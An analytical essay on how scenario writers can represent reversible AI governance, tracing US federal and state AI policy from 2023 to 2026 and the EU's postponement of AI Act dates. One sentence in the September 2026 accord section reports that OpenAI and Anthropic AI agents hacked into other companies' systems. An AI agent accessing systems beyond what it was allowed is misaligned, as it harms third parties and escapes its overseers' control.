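# Policy reversals in scenarios of AI governance: how to represent rules that can be undone

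## Scenario sets and the ways governance can change

AI governance consists of the laws, agency rules, company promises and international agreements through which people try to control how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Nobody can predict its course with much confidence, so governments, companies and research groups test their plans against scenarios, which are accounts of how the next five or ten years might go. Scenario writers often treat government control as a level that rises, falls or stays put, but real policy has changed direction more than that allows. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that US President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Scenario writers need a way to represent a rule that one government makes and the next undoes, and they need to know when such reversals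 matter to the people who will use the scenario.

### Scenarios, axes and end states

A scenario set is a small group of contrasting, internally consistent accounts of the future, used to test plans rather than to make predictions. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement than the field's reputation suggests. A scenario concerns the future and forces outside the organisation, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), which presents software for generating scenarios, adds that each story should bear on the user's decisions and challenge the user's expectations. "Plausible" here means only that the story could happen. *Polyscene* treats all the scenarios in a set as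 equally plausible and does not rank them.

The best-known way to build a set of scenarios uses axes. An axis, or critical uncertainty, is a factor that the builders judge both important and uncertain, and whose possible outcomes distinguish the scenarios. In the usual procedure, described in Libarynth's *2x2 Uncertainty*, participants list the drivers of change, rank them by importance and uncertainty, and pick two from the top. Each becomes a line between two extremes, and crossing the lines gives four corners, each of which is developed into a scenario. In the British government's version, set out in the Government Office for Science's *Scenarios* worksheet, groups spend 45 to 60 minutes on the axes, then describe the world of each future and name it. There are many other methods. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) counted 23 variations of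 scenario methods in eight categories.

Abdelwahed and his co-authors illustrate the method with a simplified version of a 1972 exercise at the oil company Shell. One axis is whether the oil producers' cartel holds together, and the other is whether the Middle East stays at peace. War with a united cartel leads to an embargo, while peace with a divided cartel leads to continued growth. Each of the four corners is an end state, the condition of the world at the scenario's final date. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that many different sequences of events can lead to each end state.

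A dated narrative holds more information than an end state because it commits the writer to one sequence of events. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who helped found the field in the 1960s, reserved the word "scenario" for a course of events with its decisions and turning points, and "image of the future" for a final condition, according to Goeminne and Mutombo in *The field of scenarios*. A narrative also allows checks that an end state does not. In the Shell model, an embargo can last only while the cartel is united, and the software has to test that condition at every step.

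Some AI scenario sets combine the two approaches. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four government responses to advanced AI: light regulation much like today's, a US national project, mutual threats of sabotage between countries, and an internationally agreed halt. Barnett and Scher also draw a tree of how one response could lead to another, and they doubt that light regulation would be stable in the long run.

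### Three paths to the same level of regulation

The monotonic assumption, stated or not, is that governance moves in only one direction over the scenario's period. If r(t) is the strictness of regulation at time t, a rising path has r(s) ≤ r(t) whenever s comes before t, and a falling path has r(s) ≥ r(t). On either path, strictness can stay the same for a while.

In an imaginary country, the rules for developers of the most capable AI models have four possible levels. At level 0 the developers have no binding duties. At level 1 they must publish a safety policy, at level 2 they must also report serious incidents, and at level 3 they must also let outsiders test a model before its release. The following three paths all end at level 3 in 2030.

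| Path | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rise, repeal, re-enactment | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Late jump after an incident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A scenario set that records only the end state treats these three paths as one scenario, but they differ for a company with a model due for release in 2029. The company has to report incidents on the first path and has no duties on the other two. After a repeal, it already has a testing programme and has to decide whether to close it, which would be a costly mistake with re-enactment a year away. Before a late jump, it has no programme, and in 2030 it will compete with every other developer for the same few outside testers.

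A government that expects a steady rise can hire inspectors a few at a time. If it expects a repeal, it has reason to choose a legal form that its successor will find hard to revoke, and to keep expert staff and records outside the scope of the repeal. In the late jump, a ministry benefits from having a draft bill ready, because otherwise officials will write the law in the weeks after the accident.

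The paths also call for different warning signs. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to set triggers for reassessment in advance. Their examples include AI systems becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks on their own. Such triggers track what AI can do, but someone worried about a repeal also needs political ones, such as an election, a court ruling or the expiry date of a law.

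Role-play gives some support to the two less orderly paths. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the lessons three facilitators drew from 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The facilitators reported that government policy was usually slow and reactive, and that elections disrupted long-term US strategy. These are recollections of games whose players brought their own ideas of politics, so they are weak evidence of how likely either path is.

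The monotonic assumption is similar to what *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a critique of global environmental scenarios, calls "continuity bias", the habit of assuming smooth change. The paper traces this habit to gradualist theories of history, scientific caution, closeness to policymakers and the convenience of equations fitted to the past. But whether change is smooth is a separate question from whether it reverses. The late jump in the table is abrupt but still monotonic, while a regulator who relaxes a rule slightly every year after a long period of tightening produces a smooth reversal. *Global Discontinuity* also reserves its key term for lasting shifts in structure, excluding temporary disturbances after which a system returns to its earlier course. A repeal followed quickly by re-enactment could count as such a disturbance, so a writer might avoid continuity bias and still omit this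 kind of reversal.

A simple count gives an idea of how much the assumption excludes. If a single rule is either in force or not at each of four yearly checks, and is in force at the last, there are eight possible histories. In only four of them is the rule never repealed once adopted. With ten yearly checks, there are 512 histories, and the rule is never repealed in ten of them. In most of the other 502, the rule is adopted and repealed implausibly often, and the count doesn't show how probable any history is. Still, a writer who draws only monotonic lines excludes all 502 without considering whether any are plausible.

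### Kinds of change

A policy reversal is a deliberate change that undoes an earlier decision or moves policy in the opposite direction. A scenario can contain several kinds of events that fit this definition fully or partly.

| Kind of change | What happens | What remains on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | A body with the power to do so withdraws a rule in force | Nothing |
| Veto | A president or governor rejects a bill that the legislature has passed | A bill that never took effect |
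| Lapse | A rule reaches its expiry date and nobody renews it | An expired text |
| Delay | Lawmakers or regulators postpone the date on which a duty begins | The full rule, with a later date |
| Weakening by non-enforcement | Regulators stop inspecting, prosecuting or hiring | The full rule |
| Renaming with a new mission | A government keeps an organisation but changes its name and purpose | The organisation, with a new mandate |
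| Replacement | A new rule takes the place of an old one | The new rule |

A veto reverses the legislature's decision but doesn't change the rules in force, so a chart of those rules won't show it. A rule can lapse without any decision, and a lapse counts as a reversal only when someone chose to let the rule expire. Replacing a rule may or may not be a reversal, since the new rule may be stricter than the old one.

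Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish four modes of institutional change. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, lawmakers add new rules on top of the old. Drift occurs when circumstances change and nobody updates the rule. Conversion occurs when people turn an existing rule or organisation to new ends, as when the YMCA moved from a mainly religious mission to a broader community one. Renaming an organisation and giving it a new mission is a form of conversion. Non-enforcement does not fit a single mode, because it can be deliberate or result from neglect.

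Their theory also helps a scenario writer choose among the modes, because it ties each one to how easily a rule's defenders can block change and how much discretion the rule leaves to those who apply it.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

Mahoney and Thelen's theory implies that outright repeal is unlikely in a country where a minority can stop a bill at many points in parliament. They built the theory largely on old institutions, such as the House of Lords and public pensions, but AI rules only a few years old may have fewer defenders.

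Enforcement can move policy in either direction without any change to the text. The US Congress deliberately created a weak Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964. As Mahoney and Thelen recount, officials, civil rights groups and courts then built one of the world's strongest affirmative action systems on that base. In their work on European environmental policy, Lenschow et al. (2020) likewise urge researchers to examine implementing measures and patterns of enforcement, where the subtler shifts appear.

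Announcements are also a poor guide to whether a policy has been reversed. Gravey and Jordan, in *Policy dismantling at EU level*, studied attempts to cut back EU environmental law between 1992 and 2016. In 1992, for instance, the British government listed 37 existing directives and regulations that it wanted the EU to drop or weaken. Such efforts did not lead to significant cuts. The early ones were largely symbolic, and later ones failed to win enough support. Gravey and Jordan count relabelling policies among the symbolic moves. Similarly, renaming an organisation is a reversal only if its work also changes.

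### Reversibility and path dependence

A policy is reversible if someone has the power and the means to undo it. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Writers often conflate the two, partly because the classic political examples of path dependence are also hard to reverse. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argued that some courses of action become almost impossible to undo once under way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) separates the two ideas by using "lock-in" for the processes that make a choice hard to reverse.

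*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) gives exact definitions. Let the next outcome be xₜ₊₁ = Gₜ(hₜ), where hₜ is the history so far and Gₜ is a function that may be random. The process is path-dependent if reordering the events in hₜ can change the result. If the collection of past events matters but not their order, Page calls the process "phat"-dependent, using an anagram of "path".

Page's standard example is an urn that starts with one maroon ball, standing for a market institution, and one brown ball, standing for a bureaucratic institution. In the Pólya process, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After two maroon draws and one brown, in any order, the urn holds three maroon balls and two brown, so the chance of drawing maroon next is 3/5. In the Balancing process, the added ball has the opposite colour, so the same three draws make the chance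 2/5. Page suggests that this could represent politics in which a victory for one side may rouse the other. The ratio of colours can settle at any value in the Pólya process, but always tends towards half and half in the Balancing process. Neither process can represent a repeal, because both only add balls.

According to a result that Page calls the Ergodic Theorem, a system's long-run pattern doesn't depend on its history if three conditions hold: the system has a finite number of states, the chances of moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other, directly or through several steps. Full reversibility, the third condition, makes the past fade only if the other two also hold, and only in the long run. A scenario that ends in 2030 stops well before the long run, and a law can change the chances of the next law, which would violate the second condition.

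Governance can therefore be reversible and path-dependent at once. For example, a legislature might pass a testing law and later repeal it, with a serious accident occurring either before the law passes or after the repeal. If the accident comes last, legislators can bring back a tested text and recall trained inspectors, so the law probably returns. If the accident comes first, it prompts the law, but the legislature repeals it once the alarm has died down, and the country ends with no rule. Repeal is equally possible in both cases, but the order of events affects the outcome. In line with this, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) advises policymakers to plan for rollback from the outset and warns that early interventions can set a course that is hard for later regulation to correct.

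### Legal forms

How easily a government can reverse a policy depends partly on the policy's legal form. An executive order, a written directive from the US president, can have the force of law, but a later president can generally revoke it. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, therefore describes such orders as potentially "impermanent" in *Executive Orders*. Its *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives a long-running example. President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in January 2009.

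An agency rule is a binding regulation that a government department or regulator issues under powers given by a statute, which is a law passed by a legislature. To withdraw a rule, a US agency must usually publish a proposal and take public comments again. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS* explains that the US Constitution does not let a president repeal or amend a statute alone. A president can, however, influence how strictly agencies enforce it.

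The remaining forms carry no legal force of their own. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, usually by a company, that the company can withdraw or quietly neglect. An international declaration is a statement of principles or aspirations that governments adopt at a meeting. Department of Justice Canada contrasts declarations with treaties, which bind the states that conclude them. Governments can stop acting on a declaration, or adopt a different one at the next meeting, without having to repeal it.

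### The order of the work

The first step in adding reversals to a scenario set is to review what the United States did between 2023 and 2026, and how the European Union, China, Britain and the international AI summits changed course. The builder can then compare published scenario sets with this record to find where they assume steady change. The next step is to work out how a reversal should look, which depends on how long a rule is likely to last, how far party explains policy, and what survives a repeal. The builder can then assign probabilities to reversals and tie them to the dates of elections and changes of leader. Forecasters' results on the reversals of 2024 and 2025 indicate how far to trust these probabilities. Finally, the builder can write reversals into scenarios that have a fixed end state, or model governance as switching between strict and loose periods.

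## American AI policy from 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and December 2026, the US federal government required AI developers to report on their largest models, dropped the requirement, tried to stop states from writing their own rules, and then asked the same developers for early access to their models. California and New York also changed course, but at different times. A scenario method should be able to generate a sequence of events like this one, including vetoes, a cancelled ceremony and voluntary pledges.

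### The Biden order and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of its 36 pages are instructions to federal agencies on matters from hiring to civil rights. Section 4.2, the part that bound companies, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

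Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security. The company had to report its training plans, how it protected training from attack, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and how it guarded them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

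The order set temporary thresholds, which Commerce could later change. Companies had to report a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster that size, running at full capacity, would need 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical capacity, so training would take several weeks. The 10²⁶ threshold was roughly five times the computation that outsiders estimated was used to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, so the reporting duty applied mainly to models that companies had yet to build.

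Section 4.2 required a developer above the threshold to inform the government, but the developer did not need permission to release the model, whatever the tests had found. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have turned the duty into regular quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The next administration was therefore able to end the duty with a signature, whereas withdrawing a finished agency rule would have taken longer.

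Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. According to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, the revocation is item (ggg) in section 2 of Executive Order 14148, the fifty-ninth entry in a long list of Biden measures that Trump cancelled together. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform of July 2024.

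A second order, on 23 January, instructed the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order, and to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The review was necessary because revoking an order doesn't automatically undo what agencies have already done under it. Another Biden order, signed on 14 January 2025, dealt with sites and power for AI data centres and stayed in force until Trump revoked it in July.

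### The Action Plan and the campaign against state laws

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, along with three executive orders. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* summarises the orders. One directed agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and ideological neutrality first, another sped up permits for data centres, and the third set up a programme to export American AI technology. The plan states intentions and has no legal force. It was mainly deregulatory, and the White House's later summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says it called for the removal of "onerous regulations".

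The plan also recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, work with developers to evaluate their most capable models for national security risks. A scenario writer who coded the plan simply as "less regulation" in July 2025 would have missed this recommendation, which the White House expanded a year later.

By then the administration's allies in Congress had already tried and failed to suspend enforcement of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, briefly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

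The margin of the vote to strike the moratorium overstates how many senators opposed it. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to strike it after the deal collapsed, and so did others who had been ready to accept it. But there was real opposition, much of it Republican. Seventeen Republican governors had written to the party's leaders in Congress asking them to drop the provision.

On 11 December 2025, Trump tried again to curb state AI laws, this time without Congress, by signing an order that the government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI". The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered most burdensome and attach conditions to some broadband funds. It also called for a proposed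 federal law that would override state rules, and the White House presented a legislative framework for one in March 2026. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, requires a valid federal statute or regulation, which a president cannot create by signing an order. The order could therefore put legal and financial pressure on states to drop their AI laws, but each law stayed on the books until a court or legislature removed it.

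### Spring 2026

Up to this point, federal policy since January 2025 had moved almost entirely in one direction. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, saying it was too dangerous. The newsletter article *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) traces the executive order of June 2026 to that announcement. A newsletter is weak evidence of White House motives by itself, but the order's contents closely fit this account. The order deals almost entirely with the use of AI to break into computer systems and to defend them. It does not mention biological weapons, which Biden's order had covered at length, or the possibility that people might lose control of a model.

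The administration had promised not to interfere with AI developers, but it had a security reason to want early access to their models. If a model can find weaknesses in software faster than people can repair them, hospitals, banks and government networks benefit from having it before attackers do. Officials can accept this argument and still dislike regulation.

The order nearly failed when Trump cancelled a signing planned for 21 May 2026, to which he had invited technology executives at the Oval Office. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). He reportedly changed his mind after telephone calls from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, and from leaders of technology companies (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber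 Threats*).

Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed a version after all. Mitchell describes it as scaled back, whereas Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, shows how both descriptions can be fair. Almost all of the wording is the same, but BGR identifies two notable differences. The one that mattered most to the companies is how long the government can have a new model before the developer's other partners receive it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and the signed order allows up to 30, though some in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the consultations.

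Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to carry out its section 3. Under that section, agencies develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the main US signals intelligence service, uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

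The 30 days are counted back from the partners' access, although news reports often counted them from public release. If a developer took part in full and gave selected partners a model six weeks before the public, the government could have it about ten weeks before the public. The developer could also decline to take part. The section states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models.

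Trump's 2026 order differs greatly from Biden's 2023 order. Biden's reporting threshold was a published number, so a company could work out from its own computing records whether it had to report. Under Trump's order, the threshold is secret and an intelligence official applies it. Biden put the Commerce Department in charge of the reports, while Trump gives the leading roles to the Treasury and the security agencies. Biden's order required companies to provide information about their models, including test results. Trump's goes further by envisaging government access to the models themselves, but participation is voluntary.

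Whether June 2026 was a reversal depends on which of these features a writer tracks. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the June order as a break with earlier policy. The White House fact sheet presents it as continuity, and sets cooperation with industry against what it calls Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Two law firms fall between these positions. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* emphasises the change of purpose, while Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* explains how the order builds on the earlier one against state laws. The most defensible coding is a reversal on government involvement, because the administration went from cancelling a system of reports to requesting the models, and no change on legal obligation, because a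 developer that refused would break no rule.

On 3 August 2026, two days after the deadline, a White House official confirmed that the administration had completed the voluntary framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Without those details, the framework's strictness is hard to code.

### The September accord

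On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page agreement at the White House with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Its four voluntary steps include internal controls, an independent outside auditor to judge whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The document leaves open that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

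The pressure behind the accord was more public than in spring. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems. Communities across the country were fighting new data centres, which worried Republicans before the November elections. In a September poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The companies addressed part of that concern in the accord by promising to work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

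The administration didn't present the accord as a step towards regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the same day Trump said he would never stifle AI's growth, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories also disagreed with the White House about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Sacks, who announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who called the accord only "a start". Trump also ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This changes no duties, but it will mislead anyone who tracks federal policy by searching for keywords.

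Trump then gave the accord some substance by setting up a task force and choosing Jay Clayton, the country's top intelligence official, to lead it (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, had 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology, and commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Biosecurity and control, absent in June, were thus back on the federal agenda by October.

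The accord had no dates until December. After a meeting with the task force, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have held the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Even so, scenario writers now have publicly visible events to check, such as whether each company has an auditor in January.

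### California and New York

The states produced the only binding rules for frontier developers that were still law at the end of 2026, and California needed two attempts. The first was SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, which the Democratic-controlled legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, with a separate test for modified versions. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

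Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe occurred, and asked a group of academics to help develop evidence-based rules.

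That group favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in its June 2025 report. Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around these ideas, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for firms with annual revenue above $500 million |
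| Safety plan | Written protocol before training, including full shutdown | Published safety framework |
| Release | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation that causes harm, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

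For a model at SB 1047's cost threshold, the maximum penalty for a first harmful violation would have been $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The larger difference is that SB 1047 would have held a developer responsible for the decision to release a dangerous model, while SB 53 holds it responsible for publishing its plans, following them and reporting what goes wrong.

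The comparison also casts doubt on Newsom's first stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, which was that it focused on the largest models. SB 53 keeps the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for the richest companies. The severity of the duties better explains why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed, and is a better guide to what Newsom would sign in future. Someone building a scenario from official explanations alone would have expected SB 53 to cover small models in risky uses.

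New York followed a similar course in less time. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the bill instead of vetoing it and waiting for a new one, as Newsom had done. She signed it that December, days after Trump's order against state laws, on condition that the legislature amend it. The agreed version is a transparency law, like California's, and resembles SB 53. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect in January 2027.

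### Coding the changes

The table classifies twelve decisions from this record. A "tighter" decision added duties, checks or government access, and a "looser" one removed them or tried to. A "blocked" decision stopped a change, either someone else's or the decision-maker's own. The last column shows whether a different party had taken over the responsible office or chamber since the earlier decision that the new one altered or built on.

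| Date | Change | Legal form | Direction | Likely trigger | Party control changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Tighter | Rapid progress after ChatGPT | No |
| 29 Sep 2024 | SB 1047 | Governor's veto | Tightening blocked | Objections to the bill's scope and burden | No |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Order 14110 revoked | Executive order | Looser | New president | Yes |
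| 23 Jan 2025 | Review of actions under Order 14110 | Executive order | Looser | New president | Yes |
| 1 Jul 2025 | Moratorium on state laws removed | Senate vote on a bill | Loosening blocked | Opposition from states and a failed compromise | No |
| 23 Jul 2025 | AI Action Plan | Policy plan | Mostly looser | January order | No |
| 29 Sep 2025 | SB 53 | State statute | Tighter | Expert report after the veto | No |
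| 11 Dec 2025 | Order against state laws | Executive order | Looser | Congress's failure to act | No |
| Dec 2025 | RAISE Act | State statute | Tighter | Bargain between governor and legislature | No |
| 21 May 2026 | Signing cancelled | None | Tightening blocked | Fear of losing the lead over China; reported calls from industry | No |
| 2 Jun 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Executive order for a voluntary scheme | Tighter, not binding | Cyber risk after Mythos | No |
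| 29 Sep 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Tighter, not binding | Hacking incidents and public pressure | No |

Two of the twelve rows fit commentators' frequent description of American AI policy as partisan, if that means policy changes direction when power changes hands. Both came from the same new president, three days apart. The revocation of January 2025 fits very well, since the winning party had promised it in writing six months earlier. The veto of SB 1047 doesn't fit, because a Democratic governor overruled a Democratic legislature. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, had opposed the bill, and Elon Musk, then campaigning for Trump, had supported it. The changes of 2026 don't fit either, because the administration that had abolished federal reporting duties drafted an access scheme, dropped it and signed a shorter version, all without an election.

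The word can also mean that the two parties want different things, and the table gives more support to the claim in that sense. Every decision coded as looser came from Trump's White House, and every binding rule that has taken effect or is due to take effect was signed by a Democrat. The sample is small and covers only rules relevant to frontier models, so it leaves out the binding AI law that Republican-led Texas passed in June 2025, which is aimed mostly at harmful uses. Within the sample, the party in office predicts fairly well whether a government will choose duties or voluntary promises, but it is much less useful for predicting when that government will reverse a policy.

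A scenario that reverses policy at each change of president would reproduce the reversal of January 2025 but miss almost everything else. The omissions would include decisions that depended on one official's judgement, such as Newsom's veto and Trump's cancelled signing, and decisions that followed a new capability or an accident. A scenario also needs to track federal and state rules separately. On the four-level scale of binding duties used earlier for an imaginary country, the federal government has been at zero since January 2025 and California at about level 2 since January 2026. The scale does not capture the events of 2026 in Washington, so a writer also has to track government access to models separately from legal obligation.

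How often a chart records the rules also matters. A chart with one reading at the end of each year shows Biden's order in force in 2023 and 2024, no such federal scheme in 2025 and a voluntary one in 2026. It omits the president's refusal to sign the 2026 scheme twelve days before he signed it, and the cut in the government's period of access from 90 days to 30 during those twelve days.

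## Changes of course in the European Union, China, Britain and the AI summits

Elections explain part of the American record, but they cannot explain the swings in Chinese AI policy, because one party has governed China since 1949. The international AI summits have no voters. Elections also explain little in the European Union, where Ursula von der Leyen's Commission, the EU's executive, proposed both the AI Act and the law that postponed part of it. Britain changed its governing party in July 2024, but its best-known change of course on AI came seven months into the new government's term.

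### The European Union postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include software for choosing job applicants or marking exams. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties. Legislators staggered the rules' starting dates to give companies and regulators time to prepare. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several of those dates.

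| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, as in hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
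| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment took effect only six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. ComplexDiscovery dates the member states' final approval to 29 June 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), which describes the amendment as the first formal set of amendments to the Act, gives 27 July as the day it took effect. By then, companies that had trusted the 2024 timetable had already paid for most of their preparation, money that companies gambling on a delay had saved.

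The official reason was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a company following a recognised European standard complies with the matching duties, so standards turn general requirements into specific steps. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025. The bodies missed both dates, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

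Companies and politicians also had objections that better standards would not have resolved. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had argued in a 2024 report on competitiveness that the EU's digital rules held back its technology firms, and the US government was pressing the EU to relax those rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause or grace period, but in November the Commission proposed a pause. It had already announced in February that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people harmed by AI claim compensation.

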